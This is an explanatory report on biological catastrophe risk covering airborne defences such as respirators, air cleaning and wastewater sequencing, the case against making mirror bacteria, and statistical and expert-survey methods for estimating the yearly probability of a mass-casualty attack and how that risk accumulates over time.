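Patel and colleagues calculate that the United States would need to read 145 billion short genetic fragments a day from wastewater at ten major international airports, and 16 million longer ones from the nasal swabs of 10,000 volunteers. Esvelt estimated in 2022 that a system covering all 328 American ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and a basic global one as little as tens of millions. Researchers have begun pilots, but the larger systems exist only as designs.

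Snyder-Beattie's goal is to recognise any new pathogen at least a month before most people have caught it. If infections double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold in a month, so a sequencing system has to raise the alarm by the time 0.1% of people, or about eight million worldwide, have been infected. Sequencing comes too late to save most of them, but it can give everyone else time to put on respirators and stay at home.

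### Why Esvelt and Snyder-Beattie think defence can win

Esvelt expects thousands of people to become able to release pandemics, and he doubts that vaccines could keep up. A hundred days after scientists sequenced the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, it had infected a quarter of Americans. He would first delay attackers by limiting research that identifies pandemic viruses, requiring insurance for risky work, and checking DNA orders. The delay would give governments time to build early warning systems, give essential workers protective equipment, and install germicidal light. He thinks a society survives if some people can keep supplying food, water, power, health care and policing without becoming infected. None of this needs a scientific breakthrough, and he thinks a country could become "virtually immune".

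Snyder-Beattie accepts that attack is far cheaper than defence. The United States spent over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine after the attacks of September 2001, and he estimates that an attacker might need only a thousandth or even a ten-thousandth as much. But he argues that a defender with enough money can still win. He imagines ten people in ten connected boxes. The attacker infects the first person, who may be beyond help, and the defender builds a wall to protect the other nine. Pathogens cannot get through walls and good filters, and they are too small to withstand heat, ultraviolet light or disinfectant.

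His four pillars are protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, detection, and medical treatments developed once the threat is known. The first three mainly allow time to develop the fourth. He thinks they could give the world widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

The support for this approach is less independent than it looks, because Open Philanthropy helped fund both the RAND study by Patel and colleagues and the respirator project at the Center for Health Security. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings.

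### Where the plans could fail

Patel and colleagues assume wide public compliance and a swift bureaucracy, so their results show only what the equipment could do under those conditions. A large trial in Bangladesh during COVID-19 gave villagers free masks and encouraged their use. Proper use rose from 13% to 42%, and confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9%. If 42% of people always wore perfect respirators and the rest never did, a reproduction number of 3 would fall only to about 1.7.

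Snyder-Beattie replies that people would take far more care if infection meant almost certain death. That is plausible for an obviously lethal disease, but people would see much less reason to be careful with one that seems mild for months, so Esvelt also wants defences that work without people's cooperation, such as germicidal light.

Clean air also does nothing against diseases that spread through sex, mosquito bites or contaminated water. Both men concentrate on the air because respiratory diseases still cause pandemics in rich countries, where sanitation has largely controlled waterborne ones. Pathogens can also enter through the eyes, but the lungs have about 10,000 times the surface area, and goggles are easier to improvise than a good respirator. An attacker who has to use another route may therefore cause a slower epidemic, but it could still be deadly. HIV had killed about 36 million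 people by Esvelt's count.

The plans depend on a small group going to work while everyone else stays at home. Snyder-Beattie cites estimates of 12 to 45 million critical workers in the United States, and Esvelt's figure, about 10% of the population, is within that range. A stock of 30 million would cover the lowest of these estimates but only three-fifths of the 50 million workers that the Federation of American Scientists counts. Esvelt would also stockpile spare parts for power stations and water pumps, because they may come from countries where factories have closed.

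If attackers release several pathogens at once, physical defences have a clear advantage over vaccines, because one respirator filters all the pathogens while each may need its own vaccine. Simultaneous releases in many cities would still greatly strain delivery, because no region would be free to help the others. Snyder-Beattie's target is for critical workers to have respirators within 24 hours, which would be possible only if the stocks were already nearby.

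Upkeep may be the hardest problem, because a stockpile that nobody uses looks like waste. American states began discarding protective equipment bought in 2020 as it expired. Emory University's *Emory’s surplus PPE distribution supports global, local and sustainable stewardship* (2026) describes how the university gave away pandemic supplies that were close to expiry. That was sensible, but someone has to buy replacements. Governments would have to replace even a respirator that lasts twenty years five times in a century, perhaps without ever seeing it used. Air cleaning is more likely to be maintained, since it can prevent colds and influenza every winter.

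### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. None exists, but some scientists had hoped to build a mirror bacterium.

In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists called in *Science* for a halt to efforts to create mirror bacteria, and backed the call with a 299-page technical report, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules and destroy them with enzymes that fit those shapes. Both steps could fail against mirror molecules, much as a left-handed glove does not fit a right hand. Animals and plants share this weakness, and the viruses and other natural enemies that control ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack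 mirror bacteria. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*.

Nobody knows how likely a release of mirror bacteria would be to cause a catastrophe. The bacteria might find little food and adapt slowly. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance between 10% and 80%.

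The transmission threshold would offer little protection, because it assumes that people catch the disease from other people. If bacteria persist in soil, dust and plants, people can keep catching them even when nobody infects anyone else. Filters would still catch the bacteria, because filtration does not depend on handedness. But two-way protection of 10,000 requires filtering at the source as well as by the person exposed. The soil has no filter, so protection falls to 100 for someone working outside. Everyone would also need clean places to eat and sleep, for years or permanently, and crops and wild animals would have no protection.

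Existing shelters could hold only a small share of humanity. Finland and Switzerland have built enough for their citizens, who make up about 0.2% of the world's population. Carl Shulman, who writes on catastrophic risks, guesses that the populations of some rich countries could live under the strictest laboratory conditions if they had years of warning and mobilised as they did for the Second World War. Patel and colleagues recommend building and testing prototype shelters because basic questions about how well they work remain open. Detection is also uncertain. Scientists at a workshop raised the question of how to detect mirror molecules and organisms, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

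Restraint has a better chance of working with mirror bacteria than with ordinary pathogens. Nobody can find a mirror bacterium in nature, and Snyder-Beattie cites estimates that making one would cost around $500 million and need exceptional scientists. No government has an obvious use for an organism that could destroy its own farms. A release might be impossible to reverse, but the danger does not arise if the few people able to make one choose not to.

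Scientists have broadly agreed not to create mirror bacteria. Some signatories of the warning had worked towards mirror life themselves, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that they do not believe anyone is now pursuing mirror bacteria. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, and the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund such work, according to ECOticias.

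These are recommendations and voluntary commitments, and scientists still disagree about which earlier steps to forbid. United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology* considers mirror molecules low-risk, and some may make useful medicines. But WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warns that some larger mirror components could be key precursors of a living mirror organism. If research stops just short of creating one, the last step may become easy enough for someone who hasn't made these commitments to complete. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) therefore recommends starting with an international code of conduct, as a step towards government regulation.

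### Where the attacker's advantage goes

Physical defences could greatly reduce the attacker's advantage when a disease spreads through the air from person to person. An attacker would gain little by choosing an unfamiliar pathogen if filters and clean air stopped it anyway. But no country has yet shown that it can stop a highly contagious disease this way, and the first people infected would still be unprotected.

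Much of the attacker's remaining advantage would lie in whatever the defences don't cover. An attacker could choose a different route of transmission, or wait until a stockpile had expired. Defenders have a realistic chance of covering the main routes, but they have to keep them covered. If a pathogen can live in the environment and infect crops as well as people, barriers may keep some people alive without ending the danger, and only preventing its creation would protect everything else.

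## How can the probability of an unprecedented mass-casualty event be estimated?

A government deciding whether to replace its respirators every twenty years needs a rough estimate of how likely an attack is. It cannot look up the figure, because no deliberate release of a pathogen is known to have killed 100,000 people since the Second World War. Analysts can count the years without such an event, extrapolate from smaller events, multiply the probabilities of each step in an attack, or ask experts. The results can differ a hundredfold, partly because every method has weaknesses and partly because the estimates often refer to different events.

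### Eighty years without an event

If a catastrophe has the same probability p every year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p reasonably consistent with a record of no catastrophes, statisticians set this chance to 5%. This upper limit is about 3/n, or 3.75% a year for the 80 years from 1946 to 2025.

Eighty years without such an event have a 92% chance if the yearly risk is 0.1% and a 45% chance if it is 1%, so the record barely helps distinguish between those two risks. This 95% upper bound is therefore not an estimate of the risk. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without an event.

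A single estimate from zero events requires an assumption about how likely each value of p was beforehand. Treating all values as equally likely gives 1/(n + 2), or 1.2% a year. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.6% from the same record.

The calculation also assumes that the risk has not changed. If the AI models that have appeared since the start of 2023 changed it, only the three years from 2023 to 2025 are relevant, and the upper bound is 63%.

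### Which events belong in the count?

Whether the number of past mass-casualty events is zero depends on what counts as one. During its war in China, Japan's army spread plague, cholera and other diseases among civilians. Estimates of the deaths vary enormously, with the highest at several hundred thousand. In 1977, a strain of influenza that had disappeared in the 1950s came back almost unchanged, which led many scientists to suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. By one estimate, it killed 700,000 people. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory.

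| What counts, if it killed over 100,000 people | Years | Events | Average yearly rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate releases since 1946 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 3.75% |
| Deliberate releases since 1937, with the highest estimates for China | 89 | 1 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| All human-caused epidemics since 1946, including the 1977 influenza | 80 | 1 | 1.25% | 5.9% |
| The same, if COVID-19 came from a laboratory | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | 7.9% |

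The biological attacks and weapons programmes of the past eighty years differ so much that it is unclear what to conclude from them as a group. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret programme that made smallpox virus by the tonne, but never used it in a war. Aum Shinrikyo tried to kill large numbers of people. In 1993 the sect sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of its building in Tokyo, but it had grown a strain that vets use as a vaccine, and nobody is known to have died. In 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, killing five people and infecting 17 others. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory.

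The Soviet government had the skill to carry out an attack but strong reasons not to. Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill many people but lacked the skill. The sender of the letters had the skill, but chose a disease that doesn't spread from person to person. None of these cases shows what would happen if a group had the skill, the motive and a contagious pathogen.

The probability can also be estimated per attempt instead of per year. Suppose five groups have seriously tried to cause mass deaths with a pathogen since 1945, and all five failed. The 95% upper bound on the chance that the next attempt succeeds is then 45%. Five failures are therefore weak evidence that a sixth group would fail, particularly if it had better tools.

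*Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, a report on a Swiss initiative, notes that most participants considered the risk of misuse very low compared with other criminal and terrorist threats. They pointed out that many of the tools had existed for years, yet there had been only one large-scale case of misuse connected with research, the anthrax letters. That is a fair argument about how often people misuse biology, but it provides little information about how much harm the worst case could do.

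### Extending the pattern of smaller events

Many small events can reveal something about large ones that have not happened, if the sizes follow a regular pattern. In a power law, the probability that an event above some threshold m reaches size x is:

P(X ≥ x) = (m/x)^α

The exponent α controls how quickly large events become rare. If α is 1, one event in 1,000 is at least 1,000 times the threshold. If α is 1.5, only one in about 32,000 is, about a 32-fold difference. At ten times the threshold, the two probabilities differ only about threefold. Most recorded events are near the threshold, where the two values of α are hard to tell apart, but the forecast is about events far above it.

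Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used this method to ask whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a statistical outlier. Their database contained 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007. The attack on New York killed 2,749 people by their count, more than five times as many as the next largest. They removed the New York attack from the data, drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining attacks, and fitted a power law to the attacks in each sample that killed at least ten people. Their exponent of 2.4 describes the density of attacks at each size and corresponds to an α of 1.4.

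On average, the fitted power-law curves gave each deadly attack a 0.0027% chance of killing at least 2,749 people, the toll used for 9/11. Over 13,274 attacks, that gives 0.36 expected attacks of this size and a 1 − e^(−0.36), or 30%, chance of at least one. Two other types of curve fitted the data about as well and gave 19% and 11%. When Clauset and Woodard also let the fitting threshold vary, the power law gave 35%, with a 90% interval from 18% to 67%. They concluded that 9/11 was not a statistical outlier.

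They also forecast a 19–46% chance of at least one attack of that size between 2012 and 2021 if terrorism continued at its 2007 level of about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, and a 4–12% chance if that number fell to 400. A single decade can't show whether these forecasts were good, because most of them are compatible with either an attack or no attack.

The method becomes much less reliable far beyond the largest recorded attack. With 2,000 deadly attacks a year, an α of 1.4 implies an attack that kills a million people about once in 60,000 years. But international attacks, in which the attacker and target come from different countries, make up 12% of the database and have a heavier tail, with an α of about 0.93. Extending their curve to a million deaths implies one that deadly roughly once in 2,000 years. The database contains no attack close to that size, so it cannot show which extrapolation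 is better.

Paddock (2013) reports in *Editorial* that other statisticians questioned the choice of curve and the assumption that attacks are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. In *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), Clauset and Woodard replied that the worldwide pattern is smooth even though each attack depends on local accidents. They took this as a sign that small attacks can help predict the frequency of large ones.

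### The tail of natural epidemics

The sizes of epidemics vary even more widely than those of terrorist attacks. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The average death toll was 4.9 million and the median was 76,000, so a few very large epidemics account for most of the deaths. For epidemics above about 200,000 deaths, the paper's estimate corresponds to an α of about 0.62.

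When α is 1 or less, the formula gives an infinite average because the probability of larger events falls too slowly to offset their size. Real death tolls cannot exceed the world's population, so Cirillo and Taleb stretched the scale to make that limit infinite, fitted the tail, and converted the result back. This gave an expected toll of 20.1 million for epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, compared with an average of 13.9 million in the historical record. They argue that planners who rely on the historical average underestimate the danger.

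Their fit implies that about 3% of epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths would kill more than 200 million people. Changing the tail parameter by up to one standard error in either direction, with everything else fixed, gives a range of about 0.9% to 6%.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, objected that a log-normal curve fits the same epidemics equally well. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. Enormous events are still possible, but the average is finite. Corral found that the simpler power law could adequately replace the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics. His estimate of α also kept rising as he raised the threshold, as happens when one fits a power law to log-normal data.

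This dispute greatly affects the estimated average death toll but has less effect on the probability of a particular disaster. On Corral's curve, about 2.5% of epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people would kill more than 200 million, close to the 3% from the power law. For two billion deaths, the figures are about 0.4% on Corral's curve and 0.7% from the power law. Uncertainty about the exponent can matter more than the choice between the two curves.

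Both analyses use the sizes of epidemics but don't model how often they begin. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) studied four centuries of epidemics and let the rate at which they began change over time. They defined an epidemic's intensity as its deaths divided by the world's population and by its duration. In an earlier conference summary, Marani and colleagues estimated that the yearly probability of an epidemic as intense as the 1918–1920 influenza had varied between 0.27% and 1.75% since 1600. In the final paper, they estimate that one would occur about every 400 years on average under present conditions, which is a yearly probability of 0.25%. They also estimate that the yearly probability of extreme epidemics could as much as triple in the coming decades, as environmental change exposes people to more animal diseases.

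The conference summary extrapolated much further beyond the data. It estimated that a pandemic killing most of the world's people would occur on average at least once every 12,000 years, even if a vaccine became available within a year. No epidemic in the four-century record killed anywhere near that share of the population.

### Do these tails apply to a deliberate attack?

Most attacks in the terrorism data used explosives or guns. A bomb does most of its harm at once, whereas a pathogen can keep multiplying, so there is no strong reason to expect the same exponent to fit both. Clauset and Woodard found that chemical and biological attacks have a heavier tail than conventional ones, but are rare enough to offset this. They would no longer be rare enough if new tools made biological attacks more common.

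The record of natural epidemics is most useful for estimating how a contagious disease would spread, and how many people might die, after an attack has started an epidemic. It is not a guide to how often someone would release a disease, because the rate of natural epidemics depends on contact with animals, travel and living conditions, while the rate of attacks depends on people's intentions and skills. Even for estimating spread and deaths, the record cannot show what an altered pathogen would do.

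### Multiplying the steps of an attack

Another approach is to model the attackers. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, describe a chain of N steps that an actor must complete to get from intending a biological event to causing one. They assume that powerful actors are more likely to complete each step but are far less common.

A simple example shows why the number of steps matters. Suppose ten powerful actors each have a 90% chance of completing any step, and 10,000 weak ones each have a 30% chance. If all of them tried, the average number of successes would be:

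| Steps in the chain | Successes by powerful actors | Successes by weak actors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 24 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 270 |

A successful attacker would probably be weak if the attack took five steps but powerful if it took eight, even though there are a thousand times as many weak actors. Sandberg and Nelson found the same reversal in their more general model. They also concluded in *Who Should We Fear More* that when the steps are unequal, the hardest one is the main limit on actors. A tool that makes this step easy can therefore change the risk much more than one that helps with the others.

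A yearly estimate also needs the number of people who would try. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the chance that an individual or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. His central estimates before any further help from AI begin with three groups:

| Group | People | Share able to make a virus | Chance that a capable person tries in a given year |
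|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a doctorate and laboratory training | 150,000 | 20% | 0.3 in a million |
| Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 20 million | 1% | 0.03 in a million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 0.01 in a million |

Righetti then allows for plots that fail or that the authorities stop, and assumes that about 20% of the remaining attacks would start an epidemic. This gives a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. He also considers future AI that would let an extra 10% of the graduates make an influenza virus and would help attackers plan. Without new safeguards, the estimate rises to 1.0%, with an interval from 0.15% to 13%.

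Setting out the calculation like this lets people see where they disagree. By these figures, the third group contains 200,000 people who could make a virus, as many as the second. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* calls it a "myth" that do-it-yourself biology could equip bioterrorists. Someone who agrees might put the third group's share close to zero. The chance that a capable person tries is even harder to settle, because there have been so few attempts.

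### Why the middle estimate can be too low

Uncertainty grows quickly when several uncertain factors are multiplied together. Suppose five factors multiply to a middle estimate of 0.1% a year, and each has a 90% interval, on a logarithmic scale, from a third of its middle estimate to three times that estimate. If the errors are independent, the product could be about twelve times higher or lower, a range of roughly 0.009% to 1.2% a year.

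The average over that range is about 0.3%, three times the middle estimate. High values raise the average more than low values reduce it, because the probability could be several percentage points above the middle estimate but only about 0.1 points below it. The average is the relevant figure for a decision that depends on expected deaths. Multiplying the best guesses for each step gives a figure closer to the middle estimate.

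Multiplying the average probability of each step gives the wrong answer if success at every step depends on a shared cause, such as the attacker's competence. Suppose an attacker is equally likely to be competent, with a 90% chance of success at each of five steps, or incompetent, with a 10% chance at each. The average chance at each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 0.5^5, or about 3%. But a competent attacker completes all five steps 59% of the time and an incompetent one almost never does, so the true probability is about 30%, nearly ten times the estimate.

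A long list of steps can also make almost any attack look impossible. Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism but reached very different conclusions. In 2006, Bunn estimated a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years. Mueller listed about twenty barriers a terrorist group would have to overcome. If the group has a 50% chance of overcoming each barrier, an attempt succeeds about once in a million times. If the chance is one in three, it succeeds about once in 3.5 billion. Those figures apply only if the group has to pass all twenty barriers and success at one does not make success at the others more likely. A group that buys or steals a finished weapon avoids many of the barriers.

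### Asking experts

Experts can take account of evidence that does not fit a formula. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters, most of whom had done well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

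The median expert answered 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a leading team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. In the influenza scenario, the experts thought the risk would fall back to 0.4% if companies kept their models private and resistant to misuse and governments also required DNA suppliers to check customers and orders.

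Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Later answers don't support concluding from this that the experts' estimate of the risk should now be 1.5%.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a newer round of forecasts from 30 superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They estimated the probability that a human-caused outbreak, deliberate or accidental, would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion of damage in 2028. The median estimate was again 0.3%, even though the event was broader than in the earlier round.

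The same people also predicted the results of the trial in which novices tried laboratory tasks with and without AI. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%, while the superforecasters predicted 16%. After seeing the results, 65 participants answered the outbreak question again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

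Experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve on written tests and overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. Neither error shows how far off the estimates of outbreak risk are, because even the people who best predicted the laboratory trial's results could be wrong about how many would-be attackers exist.

Other groups have answered related questions. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows the consensus of an online forecasting community.

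| Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in Williams and colleagues | Human-caused epidemic that kills over 100,000 in 2028 | 0.3% |
| Forecasters in Parry and colleagues, after the trial | Human-caused outbreak that kills 100,000 or costs $1 trillion in 2028 | 0.2% |
| Reviewers of Righetti, without further AI help | Epidemic that a lone attacker or very small group starts, per year | 0.1% |
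| RAND Forecasting Initiative, late 2025 | Bioengineering causes a major epidemic among people, animals or plants before 2030 | 7%, or about 1.8% a year |

The RAND figure looks much higher, but it includes diseases of livestock and crops. The first three figures are less independent than they seem, because Righetti helped write the 2025 study and his reviewers had read his analysis before they gave their own numbers.

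Individuals also disagreed far more than the similar medians suggest. In the newer survey, before the trial results were known, a quarter of participants put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. A median does not change if the people with the highest estimates raise them further. If the top quarter had all answered 10%, the median would still have been 0.3%, but the average would have been at least 2.5%.

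A few more years without a catastrophe would not settle the disagreement, because they would be likely whether the probability is 0.005% or 1%. Forecasters can build a track record on nearer-term questions, such as the outcome of the novice trial, but they must still use judgement to infer the probability of a catastrophe from those questions.

An unclear definition can make a forecast hard to check even when the event is more common. In a 2005 survey by the American senator Richard Lugar, experts estimated a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Insurgents in Iraq used chlorine in truck bombs in 2007, which would count as such an attack unless the respondents had in mind one with far more deaths.

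### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculation can give a tiny probability only on the assumption that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include the chance that it is not. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw. Suppose also that, if the argument is flawed, the probability of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The probability that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe occurs is then 10^−3 × 10^−3, or one in a million. The total probability of catastrophe is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

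A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Even hospital staff, who know that a mistake could kill a patient, get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of the cases researchers have checked.

Before a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States started running, for example, physicists considered whether it could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more strange matter. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error per step gives a 0.3% chance that at least one is wrong. Five years after the accelerator started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The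 analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, but the original safety case was still flawed.

The same correction applies to Mueller's list of twenty barriers to nuclear terrorism. If there is a 1% chance that the list misses an easier route, and that route works 1% of the time, the chance of success is at least one in 10,000, however small the probability of clearing all twenty barriers.

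When an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, a flaw in it could mean that the true risk is slightly lower or very much higher, because the risk cannot fall below zero. For a larger risk, allowing for a small chance of error makes little difference, and might change an estimate of 10% to 10.001%.

Another objection is that no argument could ever show that anything is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments can greatly reduce this problem. Physicists assessing the Large Hadron Collider gave three separate reasons why black holes would not destroy the Earth, so the conclusion could be false only if all three were wrong. If each had a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors were unrelated, the chance of all three being wrong would be one in a million. If all three relied on the same theory and that theory might be mistaken, the chance could be close to 1%.

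### Which statements about tiny probabilities are defensible?

People can justify very small probabilities when they understand the mechanism and can test it. A lottery operator can say that a ticket has a one-in-ten-million chance of winning because the draw is simple and millions of tickets have confirmed the arithmetic. Ord and colleagues suggest a similar test for disaster models, which is to check whether a model that predicts rare large events also predicts smaller, more common ones correctly. They also recommend that other researchers repeat the calculation and that a separate team try to show that the danger is real.

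Biological attacks allow few such checks, so a claim that the yearly risk is one in a billion would be hard to defend. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a more extreme case from physics. Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on the Large Hadron Collider's safety, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10^−40. Such a figure can be correct within a theory, but claiming it about the world would require almost complete certainty that nobody had made a relevant mistake.

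An upper bound is easier to defend than an exact figure, if its assumptions are stated. For example, if the yearly risk is constant, eighty years without such an event make a risk above 3.75% unlikely. The median answer of 0.3% in a named survey of experts can be reported as their estimate, but not as the known risk.

Estimates of how much a safeguard reduces risk can be more reliable than estimates of the risk itself. If a safeguard halves the number of people who can make a dangerous virus, and nothing else changes, it halves the risk from that group. This holds whether one capable person in a million would attempt an attack or one in a billion. The risk falls by less than half if the people the safeguard stops were the least likely to try, or if would-be attackers switch to a different method.

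A decision may not need an exact probability either. Snyder-Beattie puts the cost of the respirator stock at up to $500 million, or $25 million a year over twenty years. If the stock would save 100,000 lives in an attack, then at a yearly risk of 0.03% it would save an average of 30 lives a year, at about $830,000 each. At 1%, it would save 1,000 a year, at $25,000 each. A government willing to pay $1 million to save a life would buy the respirators under either estimate.

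## Can the yearly risk fall fast enough to keep the total risk low?

A small yearly risk can make a catastrophe almost certain in the long run. Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* gives the example of a 0.1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which comes to roughly 1% over ten years and 10% over a hundred. If the risk stayed at 0.1%, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for 1,000 years would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and for 10,000 years it would be about one in 22,000. To keep the total risk low over such periods, the yearly risk has to be far smaller than 0.1% or fall fast enough.

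### When the hazard rates have a finite sum

If h₁ is the hazard rate in the first year, h₂ in the second, and so on, then:

P(no catastrophe, ever) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × (1 − h₃) × …

When h is small, 1 − h is close to e^(−h), so the product is roughly e^(−H), where H is the sum of all the hazard rates. The chance of never having a catastrophe stays above zero only if H is finite. H can be greater than 1 because it is not a probability. The chance of never having a catastrophe is about 90% if H is 0.1, 37% if H is 1, and 5% if H is 3.

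If the hazard rate levels off above zero, H is infinite and a catastrophe is certain eventually. But H can also be infinite when the hazard rate tends to zero. On a "halving path", the hazard starts at 1% a year and halves every 50 years. H is then 0.01 × 50/ln 2, or about 0.72, which leaves a 49% chance of lasting safety. On a "slowing path", the hazard also starts at 1% a year, but after t years it is 1%/(1 + t/100). The hazards up to year t add up to ln(1 + t/100), so the chance of safety up to that year is 1/(1 + t/100), which tends to zero.

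| Years from now | Hazard, halving path | Chance of no catastrophe so far | Hazard, slowing path | Chance of no catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 70% | 0.67% | 67% |
| 100 | 0.25% | 58% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 100 million | 49% | 0.09% | 9% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 49% | 0.01% | 1% |

On the slowing path, the hazard falls too slowly to keep the total risk low. It is about ten times lower in year 10,000 than in year 1,000, but there are also ten times as many years over which it can add up. The two paths are almost the same for the first 50 years, so even with exact measurements of the hazard, it would be hard to tell early on which path the world was following, and nobody can measure it that well.

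The total risk can stay low if the yearly risk falls by the same proportion every year. The total is then roughly the starting yearly risk divided by that proportion. Nye (2022), in *Is Nuclear War Inevitable?*, quotes an example from Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the probability of nuclear war is 1% this year and falls by 20% each year, the probability for all time is about 1%/20%, or 5%. Nye thinks people can live moral lives with that probability. However, the yearly risk would have to halve about every three years.

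Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues found in *The Probability of Nuclear War* (1989) that cutting the yearly risk by a constant percentage keeps the eventual probability of war below 1, whatever the starting point. That probability rises to 1 if the yearly risk is not reduced, or if the percentage cuts themselves shrink at a constant rate. For example, if the yearly risk starts at 1% and is cut by 20%, then 18%, then 16.2%, and so on, it falls every year but levels off at about 0.12% instead of approaching zero.

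How fast the hazard has to fall depends on where it starts. To keep the total risk at 10%, a hazard of 1% a year has to halve about every seven years, while a hazard of 0.1% a year has to halve only about every 73 years. Today's hazard is uncertain by more than a factor of ten, so how fast defenders need to reduce it is also uncertain.

### A small risk that never goes away

Suppose the hazard follows the halving path, but there is also a constant risk of 0.001% a year that no defence removes. This is a thousandth of the total risk at the start, so it makes little difference at first, but it accounts for almost all the danger over a million years. The chance of having had no catastrophe is 48% after 1,000 years, compared with 49% without the constant risk. It falls to 44% after 10,000 years, 18% after 100,000 years and about 0.002% after a million.

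Natural disasters such as asteroid impacts may set a floor on the yearly risk. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the natural risk of human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year, a figure cited in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024). Even at that limit, humanity would have about a 99% chance of surviving natural risks for another 10,000 years. Other human-caused dangers could set a much higher floor. If biological risk fell to zero but the risk from everything else stayed at 0.1% a year, the chance of going 1,000 years without a catastrophe would be only 37%.

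Whether a floor on the yearly risk matters depends on how long the future is. *What is existential security*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a tiny constant risk is acceptable if humanity's future has an outer limit. If that limit were a trillion years away and the risk stayed at one in 100 trillion a year, the total risk would be about 1%. A government planning for the next century could keep the total to about 1% with a constant yearly risk of 0.01%.

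### Capable actors, willingness and success

For deliberate attacks, the hazard is the product of three factors:

hazard = number of capable actors × chance that each tries in a year × chance that an attempt succeeds

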